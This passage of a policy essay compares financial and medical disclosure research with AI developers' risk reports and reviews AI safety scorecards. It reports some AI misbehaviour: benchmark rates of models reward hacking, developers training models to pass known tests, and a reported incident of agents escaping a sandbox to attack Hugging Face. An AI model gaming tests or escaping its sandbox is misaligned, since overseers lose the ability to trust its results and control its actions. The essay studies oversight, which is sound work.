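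Insurers pay to produce these reports and would like to write less, which is a reason to discount their complaints somewhat. Download counts also miss the influence of a few expert readers. *Telling the solvency story* (Thind, 2017) notes that the three big rating agencies said they were more likely to compare insurers using solvency ratios that exclude certain temporary reliefs, which make the ratios look better. An analyst who does this may download each report once, but thousands of people see the resulting rating.

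Some readers who wanted to use the reports told EIOPA that the reports were hard to find and compare, and that companies seemed to have copied general passages on governance from handbooks. Gatzert and Heidinger (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Market Reactions to the First Solvency and Financial Condition Reports*, found that the average sentence was almost 35 words long. Two insurers in their study published in their own language first and in English several days later. Their share prices moved more after the English version, although the facts were already public.

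Two companies are weak evidence, but evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. Gatzert and Heidinger cite research that found investors reacted to companies' annual filings only once the filings were available in EDGAR, a free online database. There is no equivalent database for AI developers' reports, so readers have to search each company's website. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was so long that most people who know what was in it probably learned it from a journalist or blogger. A short grade from an outsider may reach more people than the report it assesses, which is one reason several groups publish scorecards of AI developers.

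### Do investors and customers react?

Researchers often use share prices to test whether a report gave investors new information. They estimate how a share would normally have moved with the market, then subtract that from its actual movement after publication to get the abnormal return. Gatzert and Heidinger calculated it for 48 listed insurers, from the day each published its first solvency report to five trading days later.

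The average abnormal return was 0.27% (95% confidence interval roughly -0.7% to 1.2%), so the reports had no detectable effect on average. The effects of good and bad reports may have cancelled each other out. Among the fifth of insurers with the lowest solvency ratios before regulatory adjustments, shares fell by an average of 2.49% relative to the market, which is unlikely to be chance.

Across the whole sample, an unadjusted ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with an abnormal return 0.23 percentage points higher. The ratio that insurers advertised had no significant effect. This suggests that investors paid more attention to the unadjusted ratio than to the advertised one, but the evidence is weak. The association with the unadjusted ratio was significant only at the 10% level and disappeared when the researchers shortened the period by two days. The analysis also included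 ten variables, and about one in ten would pass a test at that level by chance.

A larger study gives better evidence that investors use solvency figures. Mukhtarov, Schoute and Wielhouwer (2022), in *The information content of the Solvency II ratio relative to earnings*, examined 571 announcements by 46 European insurers between 2012 and 2018. Investors reacted to unexpected earnings under both the older Solvency I rules and Solvency II, but they reacted to unexpected solvency ratios only under Solvency II, which ties the ratio more closely to an insurer's actual risks. Insurers disclosed a ratio under both sets of rules, so investors probably began reacting to it because it had become a better measure of risk. AI developers don't yet have a comparable measure of risk to publish.

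The reaction to the full reports may also be slow. Rohatsch (2024), in *Marktdisziplin im Finanzsektor*, studied the reports published from 2017 to 2021 and found that significant abnormal returns often appeared only three or four weeks later. These returns were smaller than those around changes in insurers' credit ratings. A lot of other news can affect a share price in that time. Rohatsch cautiously concludes that the results point to "at least weak market discipline".

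These studies measure pressure on insurers, not whether the pressure made them safer. Customers' behaviour is easier to interpret, because an insurer that loses business has a direct reason to change. *Market Discipline in Property/Casualty Insurance* (Epermanis and Harrington, 2006) found that American insurers generally lost premiums in the year a rating agency downgraded them and the year after. The losses were mainly in commercial insurance. Guaranty funds, which pay claims when an insurer fails, protect businesses less than they protect households, so business customers had more to lose.

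Those customers were responding to a simple grade, and they were the ones who would have suffered if the insurer had failed. Most victims of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, would probably not be customers, so they would have no business to take elsewhere. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues make the related point that individuals can protect themselves by wearing seat belts but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

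### Looking safer without being safer

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known success of public disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

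That last result hasn't held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. Illness would have fallen anyway, and they found the same apparent effect in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. The grades seem to have changed what customers and restaurants did, but it is much less clear that they prevented illness.

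Restaurants were also an unusually favourable case for disclosure. An independent inspector gave the grade, customers saw it just before deciding where to eat, and they could easily choose another restaurant nearby. A business that has built its software around one AI model can't switch nearly as easily.

Hospital report cards show how disclosure can backfire. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication began. It found that doctors and hospitals shifted surgery towards healthier patients. Hospitals and patients also became better matched, but overall costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

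A hospital might turn away very sick patients because doing so lowers its death rate. Suppose it operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. Its overall death rate is 2.8%. If it turns away ten of the very sick patients, the rate falls to 2%, although its surgeons are no better and some people who needed surgery don't get it. The states adjusted their figures for patients' health, but doctors could see signs of illness that the adjustment missed.

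Financial companies also adjust their published figures to look better. Eastman, Eckles and Halek (2017) found that insurers rated below the level they wanted used accounting choices to increase reported income, while insurers rated above their target did not. Outside monitoring reduced this behaviour. Grochola and Schluetter (2023) cite evidence that banks choose and calibrate risk models to make their reported risk look lower.

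AI developers have similar opportunities. A developer could train its model to refuse the kinds of questions used in a published test without making it any safer on slightly different ones. It could also stop running a test that its models do badly on, as the hospital stopped treating its riskiest patients. Outside evaluators could make this harder by running some tests the developer has not seen.

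### When disclosure does harm

The argument for secrecy is stronger in banking than in insurance. American examiners rate each bank on its capital, management and other qualities, and regulators keep these "CAMELS" ratings confidential. The Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* considers the trade-offs of publishing what regulators know.

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) explains how banks that would otherwise survive could fail because of publication. Suppose ten banks each need to raise 100 by selling their assets. Seven have assets worth 120 and three have assets worth 70. If buyers can't tell them apart, they'll pay the average of 105, and all ten banks survive. If the regulator publishes what each bank's assets are worth, the three weak ones fail.

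In a crisis, secrecy could be worse. If only four banks had assets worth 120 and the other six had 70, the average would be 90 and no bank could raise enough. The regulator could save the four strong banks by naming them. It could also save two weak ones by publishing a list of six "passing" banks, whose assets would average about 103. In Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, the finance scholar Chaigneau similarly advises regulators to withhold individual banks' details in good times and publish them when the whole system is in trouble.

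Hiding a weak bank among strong ones can prevent a panic, but this argument for secrecy hardly applies to AI, because hiding a weak safeguard doesn't stop it from failing. The closest comparison is a working jailbreak, but a developer can admit that the safeguard has a serious weakness without revealing the method.

Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, also warn that investors may do less research of their own if they can rely on an official result, and that regulators would then learn less from market prices. In AI, outside researchers might similarly stop testing a model once a regulator had published a favourable verdict on it.

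Some scholars think bank regulators are much too secretive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) argues that supervisors should publish parts of their ratings, partly so that outsiders can judge how well the supervisors do their job. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) suggests that earlier disclosure about Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, might have let outsiders warn of problems that regulators were missing.

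The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) only partly supports the case for publishing supervisors' concerns. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough, so publication might have helped. But SVB's public accounts already showed by late 2022 that some of its bonds were worth about $16 billion less than their value on the balance sheet, roughly as much as all its capital. Few people acted on this until the following March, when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, leaving the bank no time to become safer.

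### When a duty to publish discourages testing

Publication can also reduce how much regulators find out. In *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, Prescott (2008) argues that it is harder for supervisors to collect information if they have to publish it. A bank has less reason to be frank with an examiner if investors will read its answers.

Prescott also defends the rule that forbids banks from releasing their own examination results. By Grossman and Milgrom's argument, a rule that let banks choose might not last, because banks with good results would publish them, investors would suspect the rest, and soon every bank would effectively have to publish. The Richmond Fed (2009) makes an exception for crisis stress tests, because their purpose is to reassure investors, which secret results can't do.

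AI developers can go further than banks, because they often decide whether to create the information at all. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Suppose a voluntary test is worth 10 to a developer, because it might reveal a problem early. The test has a 20% chance of producing a bad result, and publishing a bad result would cost the developer 60 in lost business and lawsuits. The expected value of the test is:

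10 − (20% × 60) = −2

Running the test is worth less to the developer than skipping it, which is worth 0. If the developer had expected only a 10% chance of a bad result, running the test would have been worth 4, and it would have gone ahead. A duty to publish voluntary tests could therefore give the public mostly reassuring results, because the developers most worried about what they would find would stop testing.

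Different rules change the calculation. The additional figures in this table are also invented.

| Rule | Expected value of testing | Expected value of not testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test, immediate publication | 10 − (20% × 60) = −2 | 0 | No |
| Compulsory test, immediate publication, with an average penalty of 5 for not testing | −2 | −5 | Yes |
| Voluntary test, confidential filing, with repairs costing 15 after a bad result | 10 − (20% × 15) = 7 | 0 | Yes |
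| Voluntary test, publication after repairs, with a total cost of 30 after a bad result | 10 − (20% × 30) = 4 | 0 | Yes |

The penalty for skipping a compulsory test has to be larger when offenders are less likely to be caught. If officials catch one offender in four, they need a fine of 20 to make the average penalty 5.

A compulsory test can still be a poor one. Suppose the developer could instead run a superficial test, which is worth only 2 but has just a 5% chance of a bad result. Its expected value is 2 − (5% × 60) = −1, so the developer would choose it if required to run one of the two tests. This is a good reason to require developers to publish how hard they tried to bring out a model's abilities, along with the score.

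Confidential filing also has a weakness. It encourages testing because a bad result costs the developer less, but if the regulator never acts on bad results, the developer may have no reason to fix the problem. In the table, the developer pays 15 because the regulator insists on repairs.

Nobody has measured how often fear of publication stops AI developers from testing. Publishing bad news may also harm them less than it does in the example. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published weaknesses in their safeguards that SB 53 didn't clearly require them to disclose. Less open companies may have kept similar weaknesses private, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

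### Should the public or the government hear first?

Bommasani and colleagues argue for disclosure to the public. They describe how tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly emphasised doubt. Oil companies likewise predicted global warming accurately in internal research but publicly described the science as uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI developers of the same motives, but they worry that a company selling a product may know much more about its dangers than anyone else and may have financial reasons to keep quiet.

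However, the tobacco history gives only limited support for compulsory publication. Outside researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the companies still confused the public about it. Bommasani and colleagues reasonably conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that someone independent must also verify what companies claim.

Litigation eventually forced tobacco companies to disclose much of what they knew about the harms of smoking. In a 1998 settlement, they agreed to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues think that publishing safety practices could protect careful AI developers from lawsuits. But lawyers for a less careful developer might conclude from the tobacco cases that it should never commission research into its systems' risks.

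Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give the most information to government officials, including details of how they train models and what they plan to train next. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards, but not commercial secrets. A developer would get its rivals' information only if it shared its own. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of the nine co-authors also worked, so it is unsurprising that the proposal takes companies' worries about secrecy seriously.

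The proposal directly addresses the risk that reporting discourages testing. Officials would know which company had reported a problem, but other recipients might get an anonymous version. If reporting became compulsory, the law could protect companies from some of the liability created by honest reports, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Kolt and colleagues also think compulsory reporting of test results could deter companies from rushing development at the expense of safety.

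The plan depends heavily on officials being able to keep secrets and understand the material, and having enough power and independence to act on it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to build much of this ability. SVB shows that even an experienced supervisor with extensive access can fail to act in time. If only officials have the information, nobody else can tell if they are ignoring it.

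The two positions are partly compatible, since Bommasani and colleagues accept that a narrower audience is sometimes appropriate. A sensible law would make the most important tests compulsory and require developers to report bad results to the regulator immediately, then publish a summary after a fixed period, such as 60 days. The developer would have time to repair a safeguard, and the regulator would know that the public could soon ask what it had done. The period should end on schedule even if the repair isn't finished, or a developer could keep a problem secret by never fixing it.

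### Who could discipline an AI developer

Business customers can put pressure on a developer quickly by taking their spending elsewhere or demanding better terms. They care most about failures that would hurt them, such as an agent that deletes files or breaks into another company's network. Few would pay more for a model just because it was less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Large customers depend less on public reports than small ones do, because they can ask for confidential evidence before signing a contract.

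Liability insurers would have a better reason to care about harm to strangers if they had to pay for it. They could charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it until it fixed a weakness. They would probably want more detail than any public report contains, and could demand it as a condition of cover. But insurers normally limit what they will pay, so they would have little reason to care whether a disaster cost ten times the limit or a thousand times as much.

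Investors react to anything that threatens future profits, including lawsuits and delayed releases. The insurance studies suggest they take notice of a figure they trust. But an investor who reads that a model is alarmingly good at cyberattacks may also conclude that it is good at programming, and buy more shares. Investors are therefore more likely to punish a developer for a safety failure if they expect regulators, courts or customers to punish it too.

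A developer's own staff understand the risks better than most outsiders and are expensive to replace. They can refuse to work on a project, resign, or report their concerns. They may already know what a public report contains, but the report gives them a definite claim to compare with what they have seen at work. For example, a researcher might know that experts review 20% of the changes a model makes to its successor's training. If the company claims in its report that experts review "most" of them, the researcher can take that specific discrepancy to the attorney general.

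Legislators can represent people who never chose to use AI and can't avoid its effects. Bommasani and colleagues point out that governments also use published information when they buy AI systems and decide where to enforce the law. Legislators act slowly, and most will never read a full risk report, but they need only a few advisers who do. If two successive reports showed that the share of changes reviewed by experts had fallen from 60% to 20%, a legislator could ask the company's chief executive to explain the drop at a public hearing.

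## How public scorecards grade AI developers

In a scorecard, an outside group grades several developers against one set of criteria and publishes the results. Some scorecards grade what companies do, as far as experts can judge it, while others grade companies' written commitments or how much they disclose. A company can do well on one scorecard and badly on another, so a grade is hard to interpret without knowing what the scorecard measures.

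### From a document to a grade

Graders have to decide what to look for, which evidence to accept, how to score it and how much weight to give each item. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, published all these decisions when they rated twelve companies' safety frameworks, so their method is the easiest to follow.

One of the 65 criteria used by Stelling and colleagues is whether a company has a dedicated executive in charge of risk. They score this from 0% (no mention) to 100% (could hardly be better), based only on the company's framework. Anthropic gets 75% because it describes a similar post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 get 25% each for mentioning a related role without explaining it, and the median company gets 0%. Stelling and colleagues weight each criterion by how important they think it is, then combine the scores under four headings: identifying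 risks, analysing them, treating them (mostly with safeguards) and governing the whole process. Each heading counts for a quarter of the final score.

A different decision at any of these steps can change the result. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted system cards and research papers. It later stopped counting them, partly because they could favour large companies that publish a lot.

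### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The summer 2026 edition, its fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders check them;
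- current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability, which covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers;
- information sharing, which covers what a company publishes, which voluntary pledges it has joined and how it responds to proposed regulation.

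The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports. They also sent every company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu) answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then assigned letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, an F is 0, and a plus or minus changes the grade by about 0.3. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

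| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
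| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leaders got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. According to the reviewers, even these three had "no explicit safety strategy" for very powerful AI and scored above the others mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The reviewers also marked companies down for weakening their pledges to pause development.

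In the risk assessment domain, the reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its evaluations. These gaps bear directly on whether a safety case is credible, but they make up only part of one of the six domains.

The overall grade therefore measures more than how likely a company is to cause a catastrophe. Meta's D- for current harms, for instance, partly reflects its record on children's safety. The grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are more relevant to readers concerned mainly with biological weapons or sabotage.

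### How precise the grades are

The decimals suggest more precision than the method can deliver. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. Suppose all seven experts graded OpenAI in a domain, and one of them changed a C to a B. OpenAI's overall score would rise by:

1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.024

That is roughly enough for a C+, and the change would be larger if fewer experts had graded the domain. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent decline could be due to one expert's opinion about one domain. The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on major incidents and military use, so the two editions aren't quite comparable. One passage of the institute's report gives OpenAI's grade as a C+, which contradicts the report's own table.

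Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud is even less secure. Alibaba Cloud's grade equals or beats Z.ai's in every domain, but its overall score is 0.01 lower. The unrounded domain scores could explain this, but the published table gives only letter grades for the domains.

The Future of Life Institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. A company would average 2.0 if all seven reviewers gave it a C, or if three gave it an A, three gave it an F and one gave it a C. In the second case, the average would depend heavily on who happened to be on the panel. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank, but the institute could protect it and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain.

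Reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators within a domain, so two reviewers can read the same evidence but base their grades on different parts of it. Their comments on military work suggest that this happened. They explicitly criticised only Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped their bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work. The institute acknowledges the tension between letting experts use their judgement and grading every company consistently.

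Few people see this much detail. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, swapped two companies' ranks, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

### Grading promises

Stelling and colleagues avoid some of these problems by grading only what a framework commits a company to do. They also publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that believes it deserved 50% on a criterion instead of 25% can point to the sentence it thinks they misread.

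Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. But a company could have scored 54% by copying the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). This usefully counters the legal incentive under SB 53 to promise as little as possible, but the score doesn't show whether the company keeps its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share its evaluation results, and a rating of the framework alone still gives it credit for that promise. A company can also earn points for setting a clear threshold, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous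 model in time.

Such ratings go out of date whenever a company rewrites its framework. The paper rates version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its online ratings.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

The SaferAI paper scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, although the AI Safety Index scores Google DeepMind much higher overall. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on threat modelling, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count research and model cards. Meta's lead in the SaferAI paper depends on how much weight each category gets.

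| Heading | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 20% | 27% |
| Governing the process | 15% | 12% |
| **Average with equal weights** | **21.25%** | **20.5%** |
| **Average with treatment counted twice** | **21.0%** | **21.8%** |

With treatment counted twice, the calculations are:

Meta: (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) ÷ 5 = 21.0

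Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 12) ÷ 5 = 21.8

Equal weights make sense if a framework depends on the whole process working, since safeguards are of little use to a company that never notices the risk. Someone who thinks safeguards matter most, because they stop the harm, could reasonably count treatment twice. The order changes once treatment counts about 1.43 times as much as each of the other headings.

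Even first place depends on how the headings are weighted. If identifying risks counted twice, OpenAI would beat Anthropic by 33.0% to 32.6%. Anthropic scores higher than Cohere under all four headings, however, so no choice of weights could put Cohere ahead. Readers can check any ranking by seeing whether one company leads another under every heading. If the lead changes from heading to heading, a small difference in the total means very little. American insurance regulators restrict insurers from advertising their capital ratios partly because customers would read too much into small differences.

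### Grading openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. It has 100 indicators: 34 on what went into the model, such as training data and energy, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41.

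A developer can score highly without having a safe model or disclosing much about its dangers. The sections on model risks and built-in safeguards contain ten indicators in total, so a company could disclose nothing in either and still score 90. IBM, the most open company in the index's history, is one of the Seoul signatories missing from METR's list of published safety policies.

The average score on Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. The project's web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers changed the indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and added four companies, including the two that came last. But Meta's score also fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies withdrew information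 they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The 2024 edition provides some evidence that a scorecard can increase disclosure. The researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, and every company that they had also graded in 2023 published new information, covering 16.6 indicators on average. However, differences in scores also partly reflect how hard companies tried to get a good grade. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to search for the information.

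| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's framework ratings | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Practice, as experts judge it | Promises on paper | What a company discloses |
| Main evidence | Public sources and a survey | Published frameworks | Companies' reports and researchers' searches |
| Criteria | 37 | 65 | 100 |
| Weights | Reviewers choose within each domain; all six domains count equally | Published | Each indicator adds up to one point |
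| Top score | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 |
| Bottom score | Mistral, F | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

### Silence and good publicity

Graders, like customers, can't easily tell whether a company that publishes nothing about a safeguard actually lacks it. The Future of Life Institute lists this as a limitation of its index. It also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' individual claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they disclose so little about it.

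DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all received an F for governance. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at these companies, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. A failing grade for secrecy is reasonable if the aim is to push companies to be more open, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that these companies mistreat their staff.

OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing relates to its internal use of new models. External testers finished only after "some period of broad internal use", and the index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks earlier. Its rivals may do the same or worse. OpenAI still led the risk assessment domain, so the disclosure doesn't seem to have hurt its score much, but lowering scores for such admissions would discourage companies from making them.

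Companies can also raise their grades without making a model safer. They can publish the standing instructions they give a model, post a whistleblowing policy, or answer the institute's survey, since responding is one of the 37 indicators. These disclosures are useful to readers, but a company that put the same effort into a better safeguard and kept it secret would not raise its grade. A scorecard can at best grade openness separately from safety, and the index does this only in part, because nearly all of its domains depend on what companies choose to disclose.

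Chinese companies may also score lower because they have less reason to make voluntary promises. Their behaviour depends more on state regulation and official technical standards, which apply whether or not a company publishes a framework. To reduce this bias, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules, but it let each reviewer decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law.

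### Who grades the graders

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and invites visitors to take action. Companies gain marks on some of its indicators for agreeing with political positions. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be controlled. Another covers how the company has responded to AI safety laws. A careful developer could lose marks for opposing the ban on principle.

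The institute chooses reviewers to give the grades, and says it picked people without conflicts of interest. But it also selects the indicators and the evidence, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute publishes all the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers can check whether it left out anything important.

The other scorecards also have ties to companies they grade. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then came third in its ratings, and Stelling and colleagues disclose this beside the score. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the transparency index, started a job at Google two months before it came out. According to Wan and colleagues, the team had already finalized the scores by then, and another member reviewed his work.

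The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, though its own reviewers decide the grades. Both scorecards rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second for frameworks, which is not very surprising given the shared evidence, so the two rankings are not independent findings.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which placed last in the AI Safety Index, told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify, NDTV reports. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was "very disappointed" by the result because Europe had been a leader in AI safety, and that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey. The lack of a survey response explains why the reviewers had so little evidence, but it doesn't settle whether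 they used the right criteria.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One, for example, covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A developer that sells access through its own service can do this, but one that lets people download the weights mostly can't. The index also gives open models little credit for the fact that outside researchers can test them without permission.

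Most of Mistral's low marks have little to do with its release of open weights. Mistral is criticised in the index for having no published safety framework or governance structure, both of which it could publish without changing how it releases models. It promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and Meta, which has also released open models, has published one. Open developers can also score well in the transparency index, where IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. Mistral's score there fell 37 points in a year.

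An index better suited to open models might also grade them more strictly. Developers can fix a weak safeguard after release if they only sell access to a model, but they can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Results from tests run without safeguards should therefore count for much more when a model is open. Mistral got an F for risk assessment, the domain that covers such tests.

### Grading models by testing them

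Some newer scorecards test the models directly instead of relying on companies' documents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common tricks.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a broader tracker, with 17 benchmarks, launched by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google DeepMind's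 Gemini 4 Argon did best on this benchmark, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. A single grade for Google DeepMind, such as its C in the AI Safety Index, does not show the difference between its best and worst results.

The tracker is also relevant to Mistral's complaint because it applies the same tests to open and closed models. The open models were generally easier to manipulate, and attackers succeeded against one Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's poor result suggests that Gray Swan didn't treat its partner leniently.

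A company can't raise its score on these tests by writing a better policy, or avoid a low score by withholding information. But it could still train a model specifically to do well on the tests, and outside testers don't have access to unreleased models such as Anthropic's Model 2.

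## What the public record shows that regulators' files do not, and the reverse

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the EU's AI Office keep their files confidential, so anyone comparing them with the public record has to guess what they contain. An outsider can assume that developers file what each law requires and little more, then compare that with what companies, journalists and researchers have published.

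That assumption could be wrong in either direction. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But a company can tell officials more than the law requires. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. That could mean a phone call or a full technical briefing.

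### What the public can see and officials may not

A filing covers one company, and only if a law applies to that company. In California, a developer below SB 53's revenue threshold does not have to file an internal-use summary, however capable its model is. DeepSeek and Mistral may well be below that threshold, so anyone who wants to compare them with Google DeepMind has to use public sources. The Future of Life Institute used such sources to compare companies in its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers could see that xAI had published nothing on whether its models can automate AI research, and that Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than its Chinese rivals about its models' tendency to misbehave.

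Public sources also go back further than regulators' files. California started collecting files in January 2026, so its officials depend on public documents for anything earlier. The institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes changes easier to spot. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition.

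SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their lobbying, although a company's position on a safety law is useful evidence of how seriously it takes its own warnings. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, the stronger bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack. Readers need to know about both positions to ask why the company's position changed. The attack may have changed its mind, or it may have calculated that tougher rules would burden smaller rivals more.

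The public and the regulator see different evidence about whistleblowing. The public can read some companies' policies and hear from former employees. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but thought that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. California's attorney general receives the complaints that employees make to him under SB 53, which the public will see only in an anonymised annual report. If a company has a good policy and no complaints, its employees could have no concerns or could be afraid to raise them, and it would take both kinds of evidence to tell which.

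Outsiders can also check a company's conduct against its promises if both are public. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't comment on investigations, or confirm or deny that one existed. The group could make its accusation from public documents, but it couldn't find out whether the state had investigated.

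### What officials can see and the public may not

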